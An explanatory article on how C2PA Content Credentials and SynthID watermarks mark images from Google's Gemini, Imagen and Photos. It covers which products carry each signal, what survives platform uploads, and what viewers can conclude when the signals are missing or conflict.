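# C2PA Content Credentials on images from Google's Gemini, Imagen and Photos

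## What signed metadata and invisible watermarks each record

Content Credentials are signed records, stored inside a media file, of how the file was made and later changed. In 2025 Google began attaching them to images from its Gemini image models, called Nano Banana, and to AI edits saved in Google Photos. Google's November announcement, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, covered Nano Banana Pro images in the Gemini app, the cloud platform Vertex AI and Google Ads. These images also carry SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark in the pixels.

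Viewers might want these signals because a generated picture of a flood or an arrest can look exactly like a photograph. *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* (Richardson, 2024) describes Google's aim as helping people learn whether a picture was taken with a camera, edited with software or produced by generative AI.

### Inside a manifest

The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee Google joined in 2024. In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) uses "Content Credential" as the everyday name for a manifest, which is a block of data containing one or more assertions, a single claim that lists them, and a signature on that claim. A file can hold several manifests because software that edits an image can add a new one and keep the old ones. Only the last manifest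 in the list, called the active manifest, has to match the current file.

C2PA mostly uses existing, well-tested standards, a preference it explains in a white paper on common questions (C2PA, 2025). Its certificates are X.509, the kind that secure websites use. The data is mostly in CBOR, a compact binary format, and a container format called JUMBF holds the pieces together.

When Gemini produces an image, the software that builds the manifest (the "claim generator") first writes assertions, each a single statement about the file. One assertion lists actions, and for a new image the action is "created". Alongside the action, the software records a digital source type, a code from a vocabulary maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The code for a fully generated image is trainedAlgorithmicMedia. Another code, compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, marks a mixture,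 such as a photograph in which AI has filled a gap. Bray (2025), in slides for an IPTC conference, showed the first code in an image from ChatGPT and the second in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 phone that had been retouched with Magic Eraser.

Another assertion, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to this particular file. A standard manifest has exactly one. The claim generator runs the file's bytes through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a short string and gives a completely different string if a single bit changes. For JPEG and PNG files, C2PA recommends hashing the file's internal blocks and listing the results. The binding is deliberately strict, so a smaller copy of the lighthouse image no longer matches because its bytes are different, even if nobody could see the difference.

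C2PA also allows soft bindings, which depend on the picture's content rather than its exact bytes. A soft binding can be a fingerprint computed from the image or an invisible watermark embedded in it. If a file loses its manifest but a database holds a copy, software can use the soft binding to find that copy. A watermark like SynthID could serve as a soft binding, but only if someone has kept the manifest and set up the lookup.

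Next, the claim generator hashes each assertion and writes the hash to one of two lists in the claim, "created" or "gathered". The signer vouches only for the created assertions. Gathered assertions come from other sources, such as a caption a person typed. The claim generator then signs the claim with the signer's private key and includes the matching certificate. For supported Google models, Google Cloud names Google LLC as the signer and "Google Media Processing Services" as the app or device.

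If possible, the software also gets a time-stamp from an outside authority, which proves that the signature existed at a certain moment. A manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires, but a time-stamp lets a validator confirm years later that the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

The manifest below is a much simplified example. It combines C2PA's field names with names from Google Cloud, and the hashes and date are invented.

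```
ASSERTIONS
  c2pa.actions.v2
      action:              c2pa.created
      digitalSourceType:   trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  c2pa.hash.boxes          (hard binding)
      image data:          7f3a...

CLAIM
  claim_generator_info:    Google Media Processing Services
  created_assertions:
      c2pa.actions.v2      91c4...
      c2pa.hash.boxes      d20e...

SIGNATURE
  signer:                  Google LLC
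  time-stamp:              14 March 2026, 09:30 UTC
```

A validator checks the signature on the claim and recomputes the hashes of each assertion and the image. If someone replaces trainedAlgorithmicMedia with the code for a camera photograph, the assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger also updates the hash in the claim, the signature check fails.

A forger can still write a whole new manifest and sign it with another key, so validators also check the certificate. C2PA distinguishes three states. A manifest is Well-Formed if it follows the format's rules. It is Valid if, in addition, the signature matches, the signing date falls within the certificate's lifetime and nobody has revoked the certificate. It is Trusted only if the certificate also leads back to an authority that the validator accepts, normally one on the C2PA Trust List. A forger with a home-made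 certificate could get as far as Valid, so a valid signature means little unless the reader knows whose it is.

### What a valid signature proves

When a manifest from Google LLC passes all of these checks, this proves only that the holder of Google's signing key signed the claim and that the protected data has not changed since. According to Google Cloud's documentation, C2PA does not sort media into real and fake or guarantee that the assertions are true. In this vocabulary, an AI-generated picture is "authentic" if it has valid credentials describing how it was made, though most people use the word differently. Google Photos help also says that users cannot tell from credentials whether a photo is real.

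Someone could generate a picture of a politician taking a bribe, display it on a good monitor and photograph the screen with a camera that signs its output. The photograph could pass every check, and the assertion that a camera took it would be true, even though the bribe never happened.

The signature also does not identify the person who typed the prompt. It comes from the vendor of the software or hardware, according to the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), which proposes a separate assertion that named people can use to document their part in a work. Signers also do not necessarily vouch for all the data they protect. In C2PA's example, the hard binding may cover a GPS location in a photo's ordinary camera metadata, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, but the signer takes responsibility for the location's accuracy only if the signer also puts it in a "created"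 assertion.

### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID is a faint pattern in the pixels that a matching detector can find. It has no list of actions and no certificate. Google DeepMind describes how it works in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025).

After Gemini or another model generates an image, a separate neural network, the encoder, adds the watermark by making small changes to the image. Some rival methods build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality. DeepMind chose to add it afterward largely because one watermark can then cover every current and future Google model, without a different detector for each. The drawbacks are some extra computation and a slight alteration of the finished image.

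The encoder, f, learns together with a decoder, g, whose job is to distinguish marked images from unmarked ones. Between the two, training applies a random everyday alteration, τ, such as a crop or JPEG compression. In symbols, the networks try to minimise the average error

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is the original image and ℓ measures how wrong the decoder's answer is. The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition at the end keeps the visible difference, d, between the original and the marked copy below a small limit, ε.

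The decoder gives an image a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score indicates a watermark. Gowal and colleagues favour comparing the score with those of held-out images known to be marked or unmarked. If four of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. With a cut-off of 0.001, the system would reject the hypothesis that the image is unmarked. A second test compares the score with those of marked images, and the system can abstain when the two tests together are inconclusive. The p-value estimates how often unmarked images would score at least this high, not the probability that the picture came from an AI.

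The watermark can also hold a message, called a payload, which might indicate the model or the customer that produced the image. DeepMind treats finding the watermark and reading the payload as separate problems. A stronger pattern helps with both, since it survives more damage and holds more bits, but people start to notice it. Logos, black-and-white photographs and nearly uniform images have few places to hide a watermark, and the researchers note that a system can leave the worst cases unmarked. Google warned in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some AI edits in Google Photos, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, may be too small to label and detect.

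In their published evaluation, Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, which puts 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. They took 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 common alterations, including rotations, colour filters, noise and overlaid text. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the most severe version of each alteration. The detector found 99.98% of the watermarks when the alterations varied randomly in strength, and 99.72% at the most severe settings. The corresponding rates for WAM, a watermark from Meta's researchers and the nearest competitor, were 90.62% and 83.37%.

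Combinations of alterations did the most damage. At the highest severity, the detection rate was still 98.06%, but the share of payload bits read correctly fell to 89.46%, or about 14 wrong bits out of 136 before any error correction. A detector can therefore still clearly identify the watermark in a heavily altered image when it can no longer read the payload reliably.

Raters looked for visible flaws in watermarked and unwatermarked versions of 1,000 generated images, giving 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws.

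These results are very strong, but they are DeepMind's own and concern the partner variant, not the version on Google's images. They also cover only everyday handling, not deliberate attempts to remove or forge a watermark. The researchers say that perfect security is impossible and aim instead to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also not negligible for a detector that may scan much of the web, because it would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million unmarked images.

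Gowal and colleagues reported that Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. Techlicious later reported a figure from Google of more than 100 billion images, videos and audio files. Other companies now use SynthID too, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners. A SynthID watermark is therefore good evidence that an AI tool made or edited an image, but on its own it no longer shows that the tool was Google's.

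### Older labels, badges and classifiers

Google labelled some AI edits before it adopted Content Credentials. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Magic Editor, Magic Eraser and Zoom Enhance already wrote IPTC metadata, which Google Photos displayed under "AI info". These labels can use the same wording as a C2PA manifest, since both draw on the IPTC's vocabulary. But an ordinary IPTC label is unsigned, so anyone with a metadata editor can add, change or delete it without leaving a trace in the file.

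People can read a visible badge in the corner of a picture without software, but they can also crop it out, as Google DeepMind (2023) noted when it introduced SynthID.

AI classifiers are easy to confuse with SynthID's detector because both are neural networks that produce a score. The detector checks for a pattern deliberately added to the image, whereas a classifier estimates from the image's general appearance whether it was AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable and expect the task to get harder as generated images improve. Even a correct classification usually doesn't show which system made the image.

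| Signal | What it stores | Where it sits | Who can read it | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Signed record of origin and edits | File metadata | Anyone with a C2PA-compatible tool | Removing the metadata; changing the file in a non-C2PA tool breaks validation |
| SynthID | Presence of a watermark, plus a payload | Pixels | Anyone, through Gemini, Search, Chrome or the SynthID Detector; the payload is a separate matter | Severe alteration or a successful attack |
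| IPTC label | Unsigned description of the source | File metadata | Anyone with a metadata viewer | Removing or rewriting the metadata |
| Visible badge | A logo or a few words | On the picture | Anyone looking at it | Cropping or retouching |
| AI classifier | Nothing; it estimates from appearance | Outside the file | Whoever runs the classifier | Nothing to destroy, but edits and newer models can mislead it |

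## Which Gemini, Imagen and Google Photos images carry credentials

Google has added Content Credentials one product at a time since August 2025, so whether an image has them depends on which tool made it and when. The table shows which images carry them as of late 2026.

| Image | Content Credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | From November 2025 | Always |
| Nano Banana 2 | Announced with its launch in February 2026 | Always |
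| Original Nano Banana (August 2025) | On Google Cloud's list by July 2026 | Always |
| Imagen | No Imagen model on Google Cloud's list | By default, though some developers could turn it off |
| AI edits in Google Photos | From August 2025, first on the Pixel 10 | On edits made with Reimagine, unless they are very small |
| Photographs from a Pixel 10 | On every JPEG | – |

### Gemini images

Nano Banana Pro was the first Gemini model whose images carried C2PA credentials. The November 2025 launch covered the Gemini app, Vertex AI and Google Ads, and Google said then that more products would follow in the coming months.

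Nano Banana 2 came out on 26 February 2026 and replaced Nano Banana Pro as the usual image model in the Gemini app. Google also put it into Search, Google Ads, the creative tool Flow and its developer services. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, wrote that Google was combining SynthID with Content Credentials, but did not specify which of these products attach both. For Gemini and Flow, later evidence comes from Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* (August 2026), which reported that users could now remove the visible AI mark, but that SynthID and the C2PA metadata would stay in the file.

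Google Cloud publishes a list for developers of the models that support credentials. In February 2026 it included only the preview version of Nano Banana Pro. By July, Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* had 21 entries, including the original Nano Banana, Nano Banana 2, the video generator Veo and the music generator Lyria. The September list also had 21, after Google dropped two preview names and added a virtual try-on model and a newer version of Gemini Omni. Only four of these are Gemini image models, and twelve are versions of Veo.

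The list has no starting dates. An original Nano Banana picture from September 2025 that lacks a manifest may never have had one, since Google had not yet announced credentials for any Gemini image model.

The manifests for all 21 models contain the same names, Google LLC and "Google Media Processing Services", so the names alone don't show which model a customer used. According to Google Cloud, images are signed automatically when a listed model creates or modifies them, so a photograph that a customer uploads and asks Gemini to change is also signed.

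### Imagen images

Imagen was a separate family of image generators that Google offered alongside the Gemini models until 2026. Google's documents describe a watermark on Imagen images but no credentials. Google Cloud added the SynthID watermark by default to images from every Imagen version that supported it, and customers could check for the watermark in the Vertex AI console. In August 2025, Google Cloud's information page for the Imagen 4 model, *Imagen 4 Generate*, listed watermarking as a capability and did not mention Content Credentials. No Imagen model was on the February, July or September lists.

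None of these documents rules out credentials on Imagen images. Google may have omitted the Imagen models simply because it was about to shut them down. It announced the retirement of Imagen endpoints in March 2026, after the one-model list and before the first list of 21. Still, the documentation gives no reason to expect a manifest in an Imagen file, and a missing one means very little.

Some developers could also switch off the SynthID watermark. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, documented an Imagen setting called addWatermark. It defaulted to "true" for Imagen 3, and developers who changed it to "false" got images without SynthID. The setting did not work through the Gemini Developer API, where the watermark was always on, but an Imagen picture made through Vertex AI could lack both Content Credentials and SynthID from the start. Gemini models always add SynthID and have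 no equivalent setting, according to Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*.

Google has probably withdrawn Imagen altogether. In its release notes for 24 March, Google Cloud (2026) advised customers to replace Imagen endpoints by 30 June. The migration guide first gave 24 June as the shutdown date for all Imagen models across Google, and Firebase later changed this to "as early as August 17, 2026". Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's changelog for the Gemini API, gave the same August date for three Imagen 4 models. In the Google developer forum post *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404*, a user reported "not found" errors for four Imagen models in a new Vertex AI project, although Nano Banana Pro worked. One user's errors are weak evidence, because Google might have blocked only new projects, but they fit the announced shutdown.

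The Russian version of Firebase's migration guide, *Как перейти с Imagen на модель Gemini Nano Banana*, recommends the newest replacement, gemini-nano-banana-2.1. That name was not on Google Cloud's September list of models with credentials. It may be a new name for a listed model, or Google may not have updated the list.

### Edits in Google Photos

Before Google Photos adopted credentials, several of its AI tools already wrote unsigned IPTC metadata, and some edits carried a SynthID watermark. In February 2025, as Li reported in *Pixel 9 ‘Reimagine’ images adding AI watermark*, Google began adding SynthID to edits made with Reimagine, except those too small to watermark. Reimagine is a Magic Editor tool that can replace a background or add objects.

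Credentials arrived with the Pixel 10 in August 2025. Google said they would reach other Android phones and iPhones over the following weeks and would supplement the older labels. An edit made with Reimagine can therefore have an IPTC label, a SynthID watermark and a C2PA manifest. Google mentioned SynthID only for Reimagine, so a picture altered with Magic Eraser may have credentials but no watermark.

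When a user edits an image in Photos on a mobile device, the app adds the edit to any valid credentials the image already has, whether or not the tool uses AI. If the image has no credentials, the app creates them only when the user saves an AI edit.

Suppose Ana photographs a beach with a phone that doesn't sign its pictures. She crops the photo and saves it, but the file still has no credentials because a crop isn't an AI edit. Next she removes a stranger with Magic Eraser, which fills the gap with new pixels. When she saves this version, Photos creates a manifest that records an AI edit, and Google LLC signs it. When she crops the photo again, Photos adds the crop to the record as a non-AI edit because the file now has valid credentials.

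Under Google's rule, the finished file records one AI edit and one crop, although Ana cropped the picture twice. It has no signed evidence that a camera took the original. If she had used a Pixel 10, the record would have begun when she took the photo and included all three edits.

The rule also leaves many heavily edited pictures without any record. If Ana used ordinary tools to crop a friend out of the photo, darken the sky and change the colour of the sea, Photos would not add a signed credential.

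Google Photos supports only versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the C2PA format, and the specification has moved on since. Pictures from some earlier C2PA cameras may not work either, because Leica and Nikon built theirs on older versions, according to a guide for news organisations by IPTC (2026). Photos also can't read manifests that other apps keep on a server instead of in the file. When a phone is offline, Photos does not always sign an edit or keep the existing record, so even an AI edit could end up without credentials. The web version of Google Photos doesn't support credentials.

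Google's apps did not all adopt Content Credentials at the same time. When Rita El Khoury tested a Pixel 10 Pro for Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025), she found that Pixel Studio, the phone's image-making app, still used an unsigned IPTC label for AI pictures. Photos from the phone's camera had a signed record of their origin at that point.

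### Why the Pixel 10 signs ordinary photographs

The Pixel 10's camera app attaches credentials to every JPEG it saves. IPTC pointed out that many earlier implementations concentrated on labelling AI content, whereas Google also gives ordinary photographs a code that identifies their source. The code is "computational capture", which means software has processed what the sensor recorded, usually by merging several exposures. Google writes this code only into the C2PA manifest, not the regular IPTC metadata, so people need a C2PA-compatible tool to read it.

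A picture straight from the camera can still count as AI-edited. El Khoury found that Android Authority's test shots at 30x to 100x zoom had an AI label, because the Pixel 10 Pro uses generative AI to fill in detail at that range. Portraits and long exposures had no such label, because in those modes the phone only processes what the sensor captured.

In May 2026, Google announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that it would extend credentials to video from Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones. Its reason was that identifying unedited camera footage can matter as much as identifying AI-generated content.

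*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) bases the policy on the "implied truth effect". If companies label only AI pictures, people tend to assume that unlabeled pictures are not AI. The term comes from experiments with news headlines, in which warnings on some false stories made false stories without warnings seem more accurate. Google therefore wants to stop sorting media into "AI" and "not AI" and instead distinguish media that comes with verifiable proof of its origin from media that doesn't.

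Google has also argued that whether a picture is AI-generated is often the wrong question. Google's *Determining trustworthiness through provenance and context* notes that a picture can mislead without AI if somebody has altered it with ordinary software or taken it out of context. Google's case study in Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* says that a simple AI-or-not label can even make people worse at judging what to trust, although Google still recommends prominent labels when deceptive content could do serious harm. Both points support giving people more information than a yes or no. Signing photographs solves only part of the problem, because a genuine Pixel photo of a flood keeps its valid signature when someone posts it with the name of the wrong town.

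#### Keys, privacy and time-stamps

A signed photograph is useful evidence only if forgers can't easily get the same signature. The Pixel camera app has reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security level that C2PA's conformance programme had defined when Lynch and Hanna wrote. Before the phone can sign, it needs a certificate from Google's certificate authority, which first checks that the request comes from a genuine device running a certified version of Android and that the app is registered. The authority also checks how recently the phone received security patches and whether its Titan M2 security chip generated and stores the signing key.

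Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that these guarantees depend on up-to-date software. In August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* showed an AI-generated image with valid Pixel Camera credentials.

The phone uses a new key and certificate for every image, so that nobody can tell from the signatures that two photos came from the same device. If it reused one key, anyone could compare signatures and connect the protest pictures someone posted anonymously to the holiday pictures she posted under her own name. The content of the photos could still connect them, for instance if both show the same living room.

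Google also had to avoid learning who takes which picture. Services usually prevent fraudulent certificate requests by requiring a user account, but that would leave a record on Google's servers. Instead, the phone proves that it is a genuine device with a genuine app, without identifying its owner. Lynch and Hanna add that Google's certificate authorities do not log IP addresses or similar information that could connect a certificate to a user. Users have to trust Google to follow this logging policy, whereas anyone with two photos can check that their keys differ.

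Software normally gets time-stamps from a server, which requires a network connection. The Pixel 10 can make its own offline. It has a protected clock, separate from the one users can set, which it synchronises whenever it is online. The clock keeps running offline as long as the phone has power, so a photo taken without a connection can get a signed time-stamp immediately. Google Photos, however, may leave an offline edit unsigned.

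#### Most images still have no credentials

Google's two categories would be most helpful if a large share of genuine pictures came with proof, but so far few do. According to IPTC, several manufacturers now sell cameras that sign photographs, but many organisations working on C2PA have yet to launch anything. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials to AI-edited images. PetaPixel's *Apple Seems to Be Making an iPhone Photo Authentication Feature* (August 2026) reported signs of such a feature, but only in a test version of iOS 27. Pictures taken before these tools existed have no credentials unless somebody adds them later.

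Many files that start with credentials also lose them. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), which proposes keeping authentication records outside the image file, estimates that social media platforms strip credentials from the vast majority of images in circulation. It gives no figure and is promoting an alternative, but the general point is not controversial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads also remove credentials. It concludes that a manifest is evidence when present, but that its absence shows nothing.

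The category without proof therefore contains a scanned wedding photo from 1985, a typical iPhone picture of a street protest and a screenshot of a Nano Banana image. People learn almost nothing from knowing that a picture belongs to it. IPTC hopes that missing credentials will one day be enough to suggest that a picture might not be trustworthy. If people treated missing credentials that way now, they would mostly suspect genuine photographs.

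The implied truth argument also counts against Google Photos. When a file has no credentials, Photos signs AI edits but not ordinary ones, which is close to the AI-only labelling that Lynch and Hanna criticise. Someone looking through an album from an older phone might see a record on the three pictures altered with Magic Eraser and assume that nobody had edited the other two hundred. Google has a reasonable defence, since it can't confirm where those photos came from and a signed record of a crop would be of little use. But viewers don't know why a label is missing, so they could still wrongly assume that a photo is unedited.

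## What the two signals show when they agree, disappear or conflict

Google gives its AI images two signals so that one can survive if the other fails. OpenAI now does the same, and a help page from OpenAI sets out the usual argument, which has four premises:

1. Content Credentials hold detailed information about an image.
2. Images easily lose them.
3. A watermark holds little information.
4. A watermark survives most of what happens to an image online.

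If all four are true, each signal makes up for the other's main weakness. Viewers can see the full record until it is lost, and after that they can at least find out that an AI tool was involved.

An intact manifest records the signer and how much of the image AI made, whereas SynthID alone doesn't identify which company's AI was used. In September 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues) found SynthID in images from ChatGPT and Runway as well as Gemini.

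The difference in durability is partly intentional. A digital signature should break when someone alters a document, whereas an AI watermark should survive alterations (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, 2026). How well this works depends on what people do with the image.

### One Gemini image, from download to screenshot

Suppose Ben asks Gemini for a picture of a lighthouse and downloads it. The file has both signals. A validator finds Google LLC's signature, the code for a fully generated image, and a hash that matches the file. Google's detector finds SynthID.

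Ben then crops the picture in an editor that doesn't support C2PA. Cropping changes the bytes, so the hard binding no longer matches. If the editor discards metadata when it saves, the manifest is missing. If the editor copies the old manifest into the new file, the manifest is broken: a validator can read it, but it doesn't match the picture. SynthID should survive either way, because DeepMind trained it to withstand cropping.

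A broken manifest is evidence that somebody changed the file after signing, or attached the manifest to a different picture, but it doesn't show whether the change was a harmless crop or a forgery. A missing manifest leaves nothing to check, so a deliberate deletion can look less suspicious than a careless crop. El Khoury got both results when she tested Pixel 10 photos for Android Authority. After she removed the manifest from an AI-edited photo, neither Google Photos nor the Content Credentials website showed any sign of AI. The website reported tampering when she swapped the manifests of an original and its edited version.

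El Khoury suggests that a missing manifest is informative when a photo's ordinary camera data names a Pixel 10. That phone signs every JPEG, so someone may have removed the credentials or faked the camera's name. But Google Photos can also lose the credentials when it saves an edit offline.

Next, Ben posts his crop on a social platform, which makes its own compressed copy and probably discards any remaining manifest. If he had posted the original, the platform could have read the manifest first and put an AI label on the post. But a copy of the image downloaded from the post usually wouldn't include that label.

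Finally, someone takes a screenshot of the post. Her phone creates a new file with no manifest from Google, so SynthID is the only signal that might remain. It has a good chance of surviving, judging by the severe alterations that Gowal and colleagues tested. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) simulated screenshots of 500 images and detected the watermark in every one, but it used Meta's Pixel Seal, not SynthID. A viewer can probably still learn from SynthID that AI made or edited the lighthouse picture, but not that Gemini made it, when it was made, or that Ben cropped it.

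### Which platforms keep the signals

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, audited social platforms in October 2025 and found that they often failed to label AI content. Its second audit, in March 2026, covered images and videos from Google, OpenAI and Meta. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported that Google was applying C2PA metadata more consistently and that every platform except Instagram had improved.

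These audits measured labels, but Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined what was left in the files. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools, then downloaded them 24 hours later. The table compares their results with their summary of Indicator's March figures.

| Platform | Labelled in March | Labelled in September | C2PA data in downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
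| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 | Mostly gone |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 | Original mostly gone; TikTok added its own |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 | Mostly gone |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 | Present in some files |

The platforms removed most of the original signals but left those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect, which for a Gemini image means SynthID. This result fits well with the argument for using two signals, but the test covered at most one image and one video per tool, uploaded from a single account.

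The platforms labelled all seven uploads of Gemini's files, which did better than most. But files with intact manifests weren't always labelled. TikTok didn't label some images from OpenAI and Runway, and YouTube didn't label a video from OpenAI. In March, YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

Labels were rarer on posts that the researchers had not made. The researchers searched for words such as "war", "disaster" and "politician" and identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform's AI label. Posts that people had openly tagged as AI were labelled more often, perhaps because their creators were less likely to have removed the signals.

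### Deliberate removal and forgery

Watermarks are less durable when someone tries to remove them. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, neutralised SynthID in a set of Gemini images. Gemini still recognised all of its own images without the watermark, probably from flaws that the removal had made worse. A successful removal may therefore leave other traces, but SynthID's detector would not find them.

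*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), rates signed metadata as resistant to forgery but not to removal by platforms, and the reverse for invisible watermarks. Together, the two signals resist both. Neither resists deliberate removal, however. The study concludes that skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks, and someone who also removes the metadata leaves the viewer with neither signal.

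A forged watermark may do more harm than a missing one, because it could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Public detectors add to the risk, since attackers can use them to check whether an attack worked. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public.

### What viewers can conclude from each combination

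Nemecek and colleagues sort images by whether they have a valid manifest and whether a detector finds an AI watermark. They further divide images with both signals by whether the manifest discloses AI use.

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Their name for it | What a viewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | Nothing about the image's origin |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | An AI tool probably made or edited the image |
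| Yes | No | Authenticated content | The signer recorded this history, which may include AI |
| Yes, discloses AI | Yes | Verified synthetic | AI made or edited the image, as the manifest records |
| Yes, doesn't disclose AI | Yes | Authenticated fake | The record is probably incomplete or misleading |

Some of these names fit Google's images badly. A Magic Eraser edit with credentials but no watermark would count as "authenticated content", a category that Nemecek and colleagues associate with human work, even if its manifest records the use of AI. Viewers therefore have to read the manifest as well as check that it exists.

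When both signals indicate AI, the case is strong, but the signals aren't independent. Google adds both to a Gemini image, so a mistake at Google could affect both. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that agreement between signals is informative only if one understands how they depend on each other.

When a watermark is the only signal, the reliability of a detection depends on how common watermarked images are. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, as in DeepMind's test, and scans a million images. If 100,000 have the watermark, it finds nearly all of them and wrongly flags about 900 others, so over 99% of its detections are correct. If only 100 have the watermark, about nine in ten detections are wrong. Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better for estimating how much AI content is circulating than for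 proving a single item's origin.

#### When a valid manifest contradicts the watermark

To show that the last combination can occur with existing tools, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and marked them with Pixel Seal. They signed the images once with a manifest that recorded the use of AI and once with a manifest that recorded only an ordinary edit. Both versions passed the cryptographic checks, because these can detect a changed assertion but not one the signer left out. According to the researchers, the C2PA specification doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made an image.

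The researchers then submitted an image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website, with each of two manifests. The site displayed the image as AI-generated with the first manifest and as human-edited with the second. Its only warning was that the issuer wasn't recognised, because the researchers had signed the manifests with their own certificates.

Their solution is to run both checks and compare the results. If a valid manifest doesn't mention AI but the detector finds an AI watermark, the system reports a conflict. This joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 2,000 conflicts. In 1,500 of those conflicts, they had first compressed or cropped the image or put it through a simulated screenshot.

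The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because comparing the results is easy once both readings are correct, and the watermark readings were nearly perfect, with 99.9% of bits right before any alterations. All the images were AI-generated, so the experiment couldn't show how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine signed photograph. It also didn't test SynthID or Google's certificates. Google would probably need to change the rule, which checks only for the code for fully generated media. If applied literally, the rule could label an honest Reimagine edit fake when the manifest used the code for partly generated media.

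A conflict can also arise without deceit. Suppose a platform strips the Google manifest from the lighthouse picture, and someone downloads the picture and brightens it in an editor that supports C2PA. The editor may record only the brightening, because it has no record of what came before. The new manifest is accurate about that edit, but SynthID is better evidence of whether AI was used.

The joint check cannot expose misleading credentials if the image has no watermark. Buchanan described an AI-generated image with valid Pixel Camera credentials, which would pass the check unless its generator had watermarked it. Nemecek and colleagues call this case arguably more dangerous than a visible conflict.

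### Which results deserve high confidence

Young and colleagues set a stricter standard. They listed 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, assuming that a company creates and signs its images on secure servers and keeps a copy of every manifest. Only two routes led to high confidence:

- The file has a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and its hash matches.
- The file has lost its manifest, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches.

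In the second case, the watermark serves as a soft binding. The hash must still match exactly, so this could work for a file that had lost only its metadata, but not for Ben's crop or the screenshot. Their stored manifest would describe an earlier version of the picture, and the researchers would treat the result as low-confidence.

There is no sign that SynthID currently recovers lost manifests for Google's images. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists SynthID and C2PA as separate checks. In the September platform test, Google's tool could still find SynthID in files where the Content Credentials website mostly found nothing, which suggests that the website doesn't use the watermark to look up manifests. SynthID could probably support this kind of recovery, since the partner variant's payload is large enough to hold a unique number for each image.

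Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should show only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to investigators. Under that policy, someone checking the lighthouse screenshot would not see the SynthID result. This seems too strict if they only want to know whether AI played a part, since the watermark is good evidence of that.

Microsoft's study warns that a watermark check that returns only "AI" can also mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine news photo, the watermark correctly indicates AI, but viewers may dismiss the whole picture. A C2PA manifest could show them which part changed. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in promoting its format, but the study's argument here is convincing.

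### Does C2PA guarantee enough?

Both high-confidence routes depend on a sound manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the C2PA specifications don't guarantee one. C2PA claims that validators can detect changes to the credentials and to the parts of a file that the hash covers. The paper says any such system should also ensure reliable time-stamps, agreement between validators and a hash that covers the whole file. It concludes that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specifications achieve none of these five goals.

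Their most serious concern is that validators don't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after someone used the camera to sign an AI image. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still showed the signature as valid and another company's tool showed it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The researchers also found that someone can replace a time-stamp without validators detecting the change. Some signed files stop validating sooner than their owners might expect. An unchanged image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later.

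Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's GPS location outside the hash. C2PA allows this so that people can remove private information later. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photo, a validator displayed the false location without a warning.

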